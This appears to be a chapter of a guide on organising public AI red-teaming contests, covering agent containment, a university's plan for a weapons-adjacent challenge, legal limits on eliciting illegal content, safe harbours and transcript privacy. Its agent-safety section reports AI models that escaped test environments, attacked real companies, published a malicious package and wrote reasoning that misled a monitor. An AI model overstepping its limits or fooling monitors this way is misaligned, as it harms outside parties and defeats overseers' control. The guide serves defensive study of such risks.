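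The public should look for jailbreaks using harmless stand-ins for weapons questions, and a small vetted group should test those jailbreaks on real ones. This keeps most of the creativity of an open contest. The public can't find flaws that affect only real weapons questions, but few participants could judge those answers anyway.

### When the harmful output is an action

An agent can send an email, move money or delete a file, so hiding its output from the contestant does not prevent harm. For agents, however, a simulated test can be very convincing. An agent that transfers fake money from a fake account has shown the same failure as if the money were real.

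Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* ran for a month in spring 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Contestants tried to make agents reveal confidential information or carry out unauthorised transactions, sometimes by tampering with the information that the agents' tools returned. AI judges gave instant results, which contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event, which gave the model owners some time to respond.

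Gray Swan's 2026 arrangements go further. Kahn reports that the company builds realistic simulated environments and, with outside help, attacks them to see whether an agent could escape. It also monitors the agents during contests. A human contestant must supervise every agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from that competition and later ones. The supervision rule makes a particular person responsible, but it can't replace a barrier around the environment because agents can act faster than people can read.

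Several incidents in 2026, none of them at a public event, show what happens when nobody checks the barrier between a test and outside systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open, and neither company noticed.

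In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, so the model attacked the real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available. Anthropic found these cases by searching records of 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

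In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It had first suggested that the incidents happened because the models mistook the internet for part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. One of its monitoring programs would have missed the worst case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. An organiser therefore needs to monitor network traffic, which shows where an agent has gone, as well as the agent's explanations.

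The October reports cover models that were intentionally given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which routinely gave models this access at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

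A public contest would usually be less dangerous than the hacking tests. The models in those tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, were told to break into a system, and worked for 10 to 34 hours in the four incidents involving misconfiguration. A contestant with an hour and a guarded model has less opportunity to cause damage. But contestants are trying to defeat the guardrails, so the organiser can't rely on them to keep an agent inside the environment.

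Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers, and much of it suits a contest:

- Block all outside connections except the one to the model, and check this before every evaluation.
- Try to escape from the environment beforehand, under close supervision, and mend any holes.
- Make sure that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't finish may start looking elsewhere.
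- Tell the agent what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the agent continuously, and end the run if it goes outside its limits.

A contest also needs a network that enforces the agent's limits, because contestants may persuade an agent to ignore its instructions. The organiser should check that no invented company, email address or website really exists. Even a careful check may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Someone should be able to disconnect everything at once and know whom to call if an agent gets out.

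These precautions make an environment less realistic. An agent that can browse only 20 invented websites may behave differently on the real web, so some flaws will go unnoticed. This limitation is reasonable for a public event because the owners of real websites have not agreed to take part.

### The handling plan at Ashby

The Ashby organisers propose a replacement for the rejected chemical weapons challenge. Two of the three model owners agree to add a filter that blocks instructions for making soap, trained the same way as their weapons filters. The third can't build one in time, so participants won't attack its model in this challenge. The chemist on the panel lists the steps in a soap recipe, and software checks each submission against the list. The recipe is harmless, so nobody has to hide the answers or delay the results.

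The new challenge also reduces the graders' work. If the four challenges attract equal shares of the 900 submissions, people will have to read 450 instead of 600, which cuts the estimated reading time from 71 hours to about 53.

Some participants may ask about real weapons, or a jailbreak may make a model give more than soap instructions. The organisers test for this beforehand with 3,000 automated attacks, and none produces weapons content. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.1 per cent. Participants will probably generate about 60,000 outputs now that each has only 90 minutes. If a quarter of those come from this challenge, up to 15 could contain weapons content. The number could be higher because participants attack more cleverly than the automated tests.

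The written plan therefore covers real weapons content as well:

1. The weapons guardrails stay on, and the rules forbid questions about real weapons. Such answers earn no points.
2. A separate filter holds back any output that appears to concern a real weapon and alerts the chemist. The participant sees only a notice that the conversation has ended.
3. The chemist alone reads the output, on a laptop with no network connection, and tells neither the participant nor the other graders whether it is accurate.
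4. If the output is serious, the chemist sends it and the jailbreak to the model owner by an encrypted channel on the same day.
5. The organisers delete the output once the owner confirms receipt, and within seven days at most. They keep a one-line description, and store the jailbreak in encrypted form until the owner has repaired the model.
6. Each model owner agrees in writing how long it will keep its own copy and who may read it.

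After the event, the two model owners will have their own vetted testers try the best soap jailbreaks on real weapons questions. They will tell Ashby how many worked but will not send the models' answers.

The contest involves no agents, but some chat models can search the web or run programs. The organisers ask the models' owners to turn off these tools. Before each shift, a volunteer will check every laptop by asking the models to open a test page that the university controls. If the page records a visit, that model stays offline until someone finds the cause.

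The panel will remove the challenge before the event if the chemist becomes unavailable, either owner refuses the deletion terms, or a final round of testing produces real weapons content. During the event, the chemist will withdraw a model from the challenge the first time it gives an answer that could materially help someone make a weapon. If the other model also gives such an answer, the challenge will end and the organisers will move its prizes to the other three challenges.

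Only adults may try the new challenge, and only after the ethics board and the panel have approved it and the organisers have sent out a new consent form.

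## Legal limits on what may be elicited, and legal protection for participants

Ashby's plan gives the organisers up to seven days to delete a serious answer about weapons. Some other outputs are illegal to possess for even a short time, and wanting to make AI safer may not be a legal defence.

Most outputs that elicitation events seek are harmful but legal, at least in the United States. The Constitution protects most offensive speech there, so an adult can generally ask a chatbot for racist abuse, read the answer and pass it to a grader without committing a crime. The exceptions depend on the subject and the country.

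### Child sexual abuse material in US law

No public event should try to elicit child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US federal law defines child pornography to include computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct (18 U.S.C. § 2256). Section 1466A of the same title bans obscene images of such conduct even if the child doesn't exist. The legal site Lawfare explains that the Constitution protects images of wholly invented children unless they are obscene, but that nearly all sexually explicit images of children would be obscene.

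Neither section contains a general exemption for research. Section 2252A gives a narrow defence to people charged with possessing fewer than three images, but only if they promptly destroyed the images or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A contestant who submitted such an image to a grader would therefore lose the defence.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but a state can't protect anyone from a federal charge. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) had federal authorisation to handle the material. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that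 builds child-protection software, said his team would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from legal liability. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute them, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only testers whom a company employs or has under contract. This would probably exclude the volunteers at a public contest.

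Pfefferkorn was still arguing for a change in January 2026, in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. A Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim concerns CSAM in the data companies use to train models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*, so it would not provide the missing protection.

### The UK's authorised testers

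British law distinguishes less between real and invented children than US law does, a difference examined in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-made abuse images is already illegal. Developers were therefore afraid to test their own guardrails.

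In November 2025 the UK government announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) adds that a group of experts would oversee the testing, prevent leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament shows that the bill already allowed authorised tests of tools built to generate abuse images. The new clause extended this to a much longer list of offences.

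The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 111 came into force two months later. That section allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they check whether a technology can create prohibited material. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The government had apparently not made any such regulations by early December 2026, so testers could not yet rely on the new defence.

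Section 112 lists the offences that the regulations can cover, which makes it a useful guide to what UK organisers should avoid. Some of these offences concern text, such as possessing advice on how to abuse children sexually, so organisers need to consider them even if the models produce no images. Another offence is requesting a fake intimate image of an adult, which a participant could commit even if the jailbreak fails.

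The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a "thing" designed or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not in force in August 2026. The definition of "thing" includes electronic information, so a saved jailbreak written for this purpose might count. The government says it is targeting offenders who adapt models to produce abuse images, and that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. There is a defence for a person who received such a thing without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, but it wouldn't help a contestant who wrote one.

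Events with image generators carry the greatest risk. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG), gives an estimate that users of the chatbot Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. Organisers therefore can't assume that a well-known product's guardrails will keep participants within the law.

Specialists can sometimes test a model without producing anything illegal. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity could combine them, so testers can check each ability separately. However, these tests may wrongly suggest that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that even after her team filtered out about 94 per cent of the training images of a concept, such as children, the model could still depict a child wearing glasses.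 A model owner's lawyers and specialist staff should do this work, rather than participants at a public event.

### Other content that can be unlawful

The table gives one rule for each of five other kinds of content. Other countries' rules differ, and several laws can apply to the same output.

| Content | Law | Rule | Whether a good motive helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist manuals | UK: Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | It is a crime to record, possess or view online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | It may, because a reasonable excuse is a defence and academic research can be one |
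| Explosives instructions | US: Title 18, section 842(p) | It is a crime to teach or distribute them intending that they be used for a federal crime of violence, or to teach someone you know intends such a crime | Yes, because this offence requires that intent or knowledge |
| Export-controlled information | US: Export Administration Regulations | Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national without permanent residence counts as an export, even inside the country, and may need a licence | No, but most published information is outside the rules |
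| False statements about real people | England and Wales: Defamation Act 2013, section 1 | A published statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to someone's reputation | Sometimes, through a public-interest defence |
| Private facts about real people | England and Wales: the civil wrong of misuse of private information | A person can sue over the disclosure of information they reasonably expected to stay private, unless free expression outweighs their privacy | It may count when a court weighs the two |

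The first two rules give very different results for the same task. If an online contest asks participants to elicit bomb-making instructions, a participant in Michigan who has no violent purpose doesn't break section 842(p), although other laws may apply. A participant in Manchester who obtains the same instructions may need a reasonable excuse, and a jury might not accept that competing for a prize is academic research. Organisers should leave explosives and terrorism out of any contest open to people in the UK unless a British lawyer has approved the exact task.

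Export controls can affect even an event held in a single room, since many students at American universities are foreign nationals. A chatbot's answer would normally fall outside the rules if it only repeated a published textbook, but a grader can't easily check that during a contest. The safest course is to avoid asking for detailed technical information about weapons or other controlled goods.

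False statements about real people are less risky while they stay within the contest. A participant who sends a false accusation to a grader has shared it with a third party, but both people know it is probably untrue, so serious harm is unlikely. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company after ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it. Publishing a contest transcript could do much more harm, because readers may see the accusation without its context. Private facts need more care because they are often true, and disclosing them to even a few people can be unlawful.

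Using invented people avoids most of these problems, but a model may respond differently to a made-up name than to a famous one. If an organiser needs real names, staff could volunteer their own. Staff volunteers would have provided far fewer targets than the Wikipedia biographies used at DEF CON 31, but they would have consented.

Hate speech can also be a crime in the countries from which participants join. Germany, for example, punishes incitement to hatred and public Holocaust denial, so an output that is merely offensive in Texas could cause legal trouble for someone who posts it in Berlin.

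### How participants can get into trouble

Participants may break the law or a contract by how they use a model, even if its output is lawful. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) identifies two US laws that a company might use against participants. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and many violations are also crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works.

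It is uncertain how far the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applies to jailbreaks. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the CFAA narrowly, holding that people do not exceed their authorized access by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. This makes it harder to treat a forbidden prompt as hacking, but the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access. Section 1201 may matter less. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI researchers because it thought their problems came mainly from companies' terms and account bans rather than the section itself.

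The Justice Department's 2022 policy offers some reassurance, since under it prosecutors should not bring charges over "good-faith security research". But the policy defines such research as work on security flaws and vulnerabilities, and it is debatable whether a chatbot that will insult Muslims has a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the definition to cover other kinds of unwanted behaviour.

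Participants are much more likely to breach a contract than to be prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues reviewed companies' terms in 2024 and found that the main developers banned many of the activities that a contest rewards, including jailbreaks and the production of hate speech. A company could sue, but closing the participant's account would be far easier.

Prompt Labs' rules for HackAPrompt 2023 banned materials that broke OpenAI's terms, even though the contest used OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have given permission privately, but competitors could not learn that from the rules.

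The contest also required competitors to act only for "lawful purposes". A cautious competitor would have had to guess whether a winning entry broke the rules. Anyone who practised on a personal OpenAI account took an additional risk, because permission for the contest's system might not have covered that account.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator could imitate copyrighted work. Each suspension cost the artist money, and opening new accounts was hard because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the other cases anonymous, and acknowledge that their evidence came from people who had chosen to do this research. The evidence shows that suspensions happened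 but not how often, and it would not include people who gave up for fear of losing an account.

### The safe-harbour proposal

To address these problems, Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

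A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, give anyone it suspended a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It could also let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the company could trace misuse and hold the institution responsible.

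In return, researchers would follow rules much like those of bug bounties. They would keep flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

One objection to legal protection is that malicious users could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, not their identity, so someone who sold a jailbreak or kept stolen data would break the rules and lose it. This is a good answer for companies, but it leaves researchers with some risk because they find out whether they qualify only after they have acted, so it matters who decides. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith, which Longpre and colleagues thought defeated the purpose of the protection.

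### What companies have promised, and what they can't promise

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbour's scope unclear. Someone competing for a prize might not count as an academic researcher.

The bounty platforms' promises mainly cover their own systems. On its *Security* page, Gray Swan promises not to take legal action against people who report flaws in its products in good faith, but it excludes third-party services. A contestant who attacks another company's model through Gray Swan's Arena would also need that company's permission. The sponsors presumably give permission, but the Arena's 2025 terms contained no promise from them to contestants.

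HackerOne exempts good-faith security research from several of its restrictions, including a ban on reverse engineering its platform. Each customer's own policy applies to its systems, so a tester who relies on HackerOne's name without reading that policy may have no protection.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that none of the ten American state bills it examined had a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

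A model owner's promise not to sue cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges, so a promise from OpenAI would not make CSAM legal. It also cannot stop a person who has been defamed from suing, or bind another company whose servers or software the event uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments provide their own safe harbours for responsible testing of illegal content, preferably in legislation.

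### What the organiser should arrange

The organiser should get written authorisation from every model owner before registration opens. The authorisation should list the models, dates, accounts and kinds of request it covers, and waive conflicting terms for anyone who follows the event's rules. The owner should also agree either not to suspend accounts for permitted tests or to restore them quickly if an automatic system suspends them. If a cloud provider or reseller supplies the model, it needs to agree as well, because its terms may ban the same requests. Participants should use accounts that the organiser provides and see a summary of what the owner has allowed.

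The rules should then list the excluded categories. Every list should include CSAM, sexual text about children and fake intimate images of real people. It should also include terrorist manuals, explosives and controlled technology, unless a lawyer has cleared a particular task. A general instruction to obey the law isn't enough, because most participants don't know the law. Company executives also have a reason to read the list, because UK companies can now be prosecuted for offences committed by senior managers acting within their authority, according to Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

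Participants may still get illegal output by accident, and the usual contest procedure would make things worse. Submitting the transcript would send the material to another person, and saving a screenshot would create another copy. Organisers need a separate stop-and-report rule:

1. The participant stops, hides the screen and calls a named member of staff.
2. Nobody copies, photographs, forwards or submits the output, or asks a colleague to look at it.
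3. The staff member takes the device out of use and writes down the time, the account and a short description from the participant.
4. The event's lawyer, who is on call throughout, decides at once whom to notify and whether anything should be deleted.
5. The model owner locks its own copy and makes any report that the law requires of it.

The fourth step is the hardest because keeping illegal material may be an offence, but deleting it may destroy evidence. The safe-harbour rule about deleting other people's data is sensible for a stray address, but an organiser shouldn't apply it automatically to CSAM. In the United States, online services must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC and, since 2024, keep the reported material for a year. A university hosting a contest may not count as such a service. The organiser should settle these questions with a lawyer, and preferably the police, before the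 event.

Participants who join from abroad may be subject to the laws of the country they are in, the organiser's country and sometimes their country of nationality. The UK's planned offence on image generators, for instance, will apply to British nationals overseas. An online organiser should admit people only from countries whose law it has checked, and publish a list of those countries before registration. Prompt Labs told HackAPrompt competitors that it could not pay prizes in some countries but did not list them all, so a winner could do the work before learning that they could not be paid. HackerOne requires members to comply with sanctions and export controls, and asks for identity and address details before it pays them.

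A contest held in one room, using invented records and with the model owner's written permission, may need only a short legal review. Local legal advice is essential if the event involves image generators, real people's names, weapons or terrorism, or participants in other countries. A lawyer should also confirm that the liability terms are valid and that minors can accept them.

### Ashby's legal arrangements

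Ashby is in the United States, so the university's lawyer starts with federal and state law. The contest uses only text, and the model owners agree to switch off image generation. The rules exclude sexual content about children, real people's private details, accusations against real people, explosives, terrorism and real weapons. Participants in the hate speech challenge may elicit abuse of groups but not of named individuals.

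All three model owners provide written authorisation. One owner's first draft gives that owner sole discretion to decide whether a participant acted in good faith. The organisers refuse, because a participant could follow every rule and still lose the protection. The owner agrees instead that anyone who keeps to the posted rules is authorised. Participants will use the university's accounts on its laptops, so they won't put their own accounts at risk. The authorisation ends with each shift, and the briefing will repeat the consent form's warning about trying the same attacks at home.

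Some participants will be international students. The university's export-control office has no objection to soap recipes, but it asks about the filter that withholds answers about real weapons. Participants won't see those answers, and the office confirms that the chemist may read them. The international office also checks whether students on visas can accept the $50 fee and the prizes.

The lawyer is on call both days. If an output appears illegal, the stop-and-report rule replaces the seven-day deletion schedule, and the participant keeps their points and may see the counsellor. The organisers add a paragraph to the consent form explaining that the model owners have authorised the permitted tests, but that neither the owners nor the university can promise protection from prosecution or from claims by other people. The organisers send the new wording to the ethics board before using it.

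## Who owns the transcripts and what privacy participants keep

The model owners have authorised Ashby's participants to attack their chatbots, but that permission doesn't determine who may keep, use or publish the conversations. Contest terms often use a single clause about "submissions" to cover four separate questions: who owns the copyright in the prompts, who owns the outputs, what the organiser may do with both, and who controls the personal information in them. A participant who owns a prompt can still be unable to stop a company from using it, and someone outside the contest may have rights over part of the prompt.

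### Copyright in prompts and outputs

US copyright law protects original writing as soon as someone types it, but it excludes short phrases, ideas and methods. Probably nobody owns a one-line request, then, but the writer of a page-long story that frames a request probably owns its wording. Anyone who works out why the story defeated a guardrail may still write their own version. European courts are more willing to protect short text. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's highest court held that copyright could cover an extract of eleven words if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

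A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing prompts doesn't normally give a user enough control to be the author of the output. Most of what a chatbot writes at an American event therefore has no copyright owner. The exceptions are the participant's own wording, when the model repeats it, and memorised passages from books or songs. British law protects some works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements for creating them as the author. At a contest, that could be the participant, the organiser or the model owner. The UK government has consulted on abolishing this rule.

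Some companies give users the outputs by contract. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), which cover its services in general, transfer to the user all of the company's rights in an output, "if any". The user may therefore receive no rights at all. The company can still use prompts and outputs to improve its services.

For short prompts, confidentiality clauses matter more than copyright. If nobody owns a prompt, an organiser can use it without a licence, but a participant who has promised to keep it secret still can't publish it.

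### Licences and personal data

A copyright owner can license a work, which lets others use it, or assign it, which gives the copyright away. Organisers rarely need an assignment. Under OpenAI's *Hackathon terms* (2022), written for an event where people build software, entrants keep their rights and grant the company a permanent, non-exclusive licence to display and distribute their work, changing only its formatting. A similar licence, with permission to edit out personal details, would be enough for an organiser who wants to repair a model or publish a dataset. Many contests also make the licence irrevocable, and although US law lets authors end most licences after 35 years whatever the contract says, that is too late to help a contestant.

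A copyright licence doesn't override the rules on personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, and it applies to organisers elsewhere who offer their contests to people in the EU. Those people can request a copy of their data, which the organiser must normally provide within a month. They can also demand its deletion in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the organiser relied on, but researchers can refuse if deletion would seriously impair their work. The regulation gives extra protection to information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexuality, which hate speech and self-harm challenges are likely to bring up. British law is similar.

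The United States has no general federal equivalent. California and some other states give people the right to access and delete their data, but mainly when larger businesses hold it, so a university or small nonprofit may owe participants nothing beyond what it has promised. In American research, people who withdraw from a study can stop researchers from collecting more data, but they usually can't make them delete data already collected.

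Access requests cause an unusual problem at elicitation events because a participant's record may contain slurs or dangerous instructions. The GDPR gives participants a right to information about themselves, so an organiser can supply their prompts, and anything the model wrote about them, without including instructions for making a weapon.

Participants also need to know whom to contact about their data. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, and a contest may have several. Learn Prompting, which runs the second HackAPrompt contest, names itself as controller for its courses and newsletter, but its privacy policy refers HackAPrompt users to a separate policy. An organiser who works with a platform and several model owners should give participants one contact address and forward requests to the others.

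### What contests have put in their terms

Terms can differ widely between programmes. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic contest at the SaTML machine-learning conference in which teams tried to extract a secret code from chatbots that other teams had defended. The organisers published all 137,063 chats. Huntr's *Participation Terms* cover a bounty programme for flaws in AI software. The security company Palo Alto Networks runs the programme and keeps the findings for itself.

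| | HackAPrompt 2023 | SaTML 2024 | Gray Swan Arena, mid-2025 | Huntr, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in prompts | No clause on ownership | Not mentioned in the notice to participants | Entrants keep it and guarantee that it is theirs | Passes to Palo Alto Networks |
| What the organiser may do | Publish every submission | Use the chats for research and perhaps publish them | Use and share submissions for any purpose, along with its partners | Anything, including selling them |
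| What participants may do with their own work | No limit stated | No limit in the notice | Share jailbreaks only after the prizes are awarded | Use it for non-commercial research and education, but never disclose it |
| Personal details in prompts | Published | No separate rule in the notice | No separate rule | Covered by the company's privacy statement |
| Withdrawal | No provision | None in the notice | Licence is irrevocable | Company keeps its rights after the participant leaves |

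Prompt Labs defined anonymising as leaving out competitors' email addresses and any other identifying details they gave outside their prompts. It warned clearly that it would release anything personal inside a prompt, although competitors had to read the section on data to find the warning. The company counted only each competitor's best submission towards the result but planned to publish all of them, so a careless early attempt could expose someone without improving their score.

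The SaTML organisers put their notice in the chat interface as well as the rules, where people were more likely to see it. According to the data card for *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, the notice said that users' interactions could be "used for research purposes, and potentially open-sourced". Debenedetti and colleagues write that participants accepted that all chats would become public. Organisers who have already decided to publish should drop the word "potentially". The SaTML organisers released the data under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice. The licence deals with copyright, so it can't waive the privacy of people mentioned in the chats.

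Honest entrants could unknowingly break the guarantees in the Arena's terms. Gray Swan required them to own any copyright in their entry and to have no conflicting duty to an employer. Someone who adapts a long jailbreak from an online forum may fail the first condition, and a security professional whose employer claims everything they write may fail the second. The licence covered whatever an entrant submitted, so it is unclear whether it covered conversations they abandoned. For a contest at DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan also required participants to accept its general terms of service, which forbid using its services for offensive activity.

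Huntr lets contributors keep using their work for research and teaching but forbids them from disclosing it to any third party. Read literally, these terms would let a lecturer keep a finding but not show it to a class.

Terms can change between editions, so entrants should save a copy of what they accept. The Arena's terms in the table predate its 2026 relaunch, and the HackAPrompt rules apply only to the 2023 contest. According to Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*, that contest's successor had separate tracks for weapons and for agents and offered more than $100,000 in prizes.

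### What remains after the names are gone

Removing names and email addresses may not make a transcript anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one woman because her number linked hundreds of her searches, including some about her town, her surname and her ailments.

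The SaTML dataset also has a code for each user, so a reader can collect all of one person's chats. Participants had little reason to write about themselves, since the task was to extract six characters, and the data card reports no sensitive personal attributes. Linking each person's chats this way would be much riskier in a self-harm challenge.

An organiser can give every conversation its own random number, remove the times and delete personal details from the text. Researchers then can't follow how each team's attacks developed, which Debenedetti and colleagues value. A reasonable compromise is to let approved researchers use a version that links each team's conversations, and to publish only the unlinked version. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data may not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The organiser, however, still holds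 personal data for as long as it keeps a list matching numbers to people.

Recognition also conflicts with anonymity. Debenedetti and colleagues name the winning teams, describe their methods and include winners among the paper's authors. A student who wants a career in security may value that credit more than the prize. But someone who won a hate speech challenge might not want the win to appear in a search for their name, so winners should choose whether to appear under their own name.

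### The login fault at DEF CON 31

The worst documented privacy failure at an elicitation event involved participants' login details, not their prompts. AI Village explains that the crowded conference network at DEF CON 31 kept losing data, so on the first morning some registration codes expired before people had created their accounts. Scale, which supplied the contest platform, fixed this by changing how the sign-in page sent information, but the change put each user's email address and password into the web address their browser requested. Security systems routinely record web addresses, so the details ended up in logs.

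Encryption protected participants' email addresses and passwords on their way to Scale, but not in the logs. AI Village removed the passwords from its own logs and says Scale gave an assurance about cleaning up the other logs. AI Village's account doesn't mention removing the email addresses. Many people reuse passwords, so a leak from a weekend contest could have given someone access to a participant's bank or email account.

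This is understandable, since there was a queue at the door and a fault had stopped people from logging in. But participants didn't need passwords. An organiser can hand each person a card with a random code that works for one session, and keep contact details for prizes in a separate file. Staff who must change the sign-in system during an event should first check what the new version records.

### When a participant asks for removal

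Suppose a woman in France enters an online contest and builds a prompt around the true story of her brother's schizophrenia. She includes his first name, the small town where he teaches and the year he went into hospital. She wins $1,000, and the organiser publishes her transcript with the others under the MIT licence. Eight months later a colleague recognises her brother in the transcript, and she asks the organiser to remove the story. By then hundreds of people have downloaded the dataset, and another research group has merged it into a larger one.

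Copyright is almost no use to a participant whose transcript includes a story about an illness. She probably owns the wording of the story, but she gave permission to publish it when she entered the event, and nobody can own the facts of an illness.

Data protection law helps more, and the strongest claim is her brother's, because the story is about his health. She could not consent on his behalf. He can ask for deletion himself, even if she would rather keep her winning entry online. (The GDPR would not cover him if he had died, though some European countries have their own rules about the dead, and a decent organiser would treat the request in the same way.)

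The organiser might refuse, arguing that deletion would damage research. This argument is weak for one ordinary transcript among thousands, but stronger for a winning prompt, which other researchers will want to examine. Those researchers don't need to know where the brother works, so the organiser can replace the story with an invented one and mark the prompt as edited. The new version may not work as well against a model.

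A sensible response would go as follows:

1. Take the dataset offline the same day and check that the request is genuine.
2. Remove or replace the story in every copy the organiser controls, including backups and graders' downloads.
3. Ask the model owners, the website that hosted the data and the other research group to do the same. Under the GDPR, an organiser that has published personal data and must delete it has to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it.
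4. Publish a corrected version without announcing which transcript changed, because curious readers would look it up in an old copy.
5. Tell the woman and her brother which copies the organiser could not reach.

She should keep her prize, since asking for privacy isn't cheating. But the organiser can't identify everyone who downloaded an open dataset, and a company that has already trained a model on the story can't easily remove it. If the organiser had required people to register before downloading, it would at least have a list of people to contact.

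Preventing the problem would have been much easier. If the organiser had sent her the exact text a week before publication and asked whether it described anyone real, she would probably have noticed the risk to her brother.

### Whether participants are working for free

Contest transcripts are valuable to companies, which is why some critics regard contests as cheap labour. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* offers AI developers access to more than 23,000 people who find "the vulnerabilities your internal team can't", and results that developers can cite in safety reports and regulatory filings. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its 19 contests since September 2024 have produced 8.5 million conversations and paid over $1 million in prizes, or about 12 cents a conversation. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that the company has raised $40 million from investors. These figures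 aren't strictly comparable, because some conversations last seconds and the investors are also paying for the company's other products, but they suggest that contestants receive a small part of the value.

Contestants working for prizes also risk earning nothing if they find nothing, whereas employees are paid either way. Anthropic's 2025 contest on chemical weapons questions paid an average of nearly $15 per hour of work, but all of the money went to four of the 339 participants. Small winnings may also be delayed. In Gray Swan's 2025 DEF CON contest, the company paid participants only after they had won more than $100 in total, and it carried smaller amounts over to later contests.

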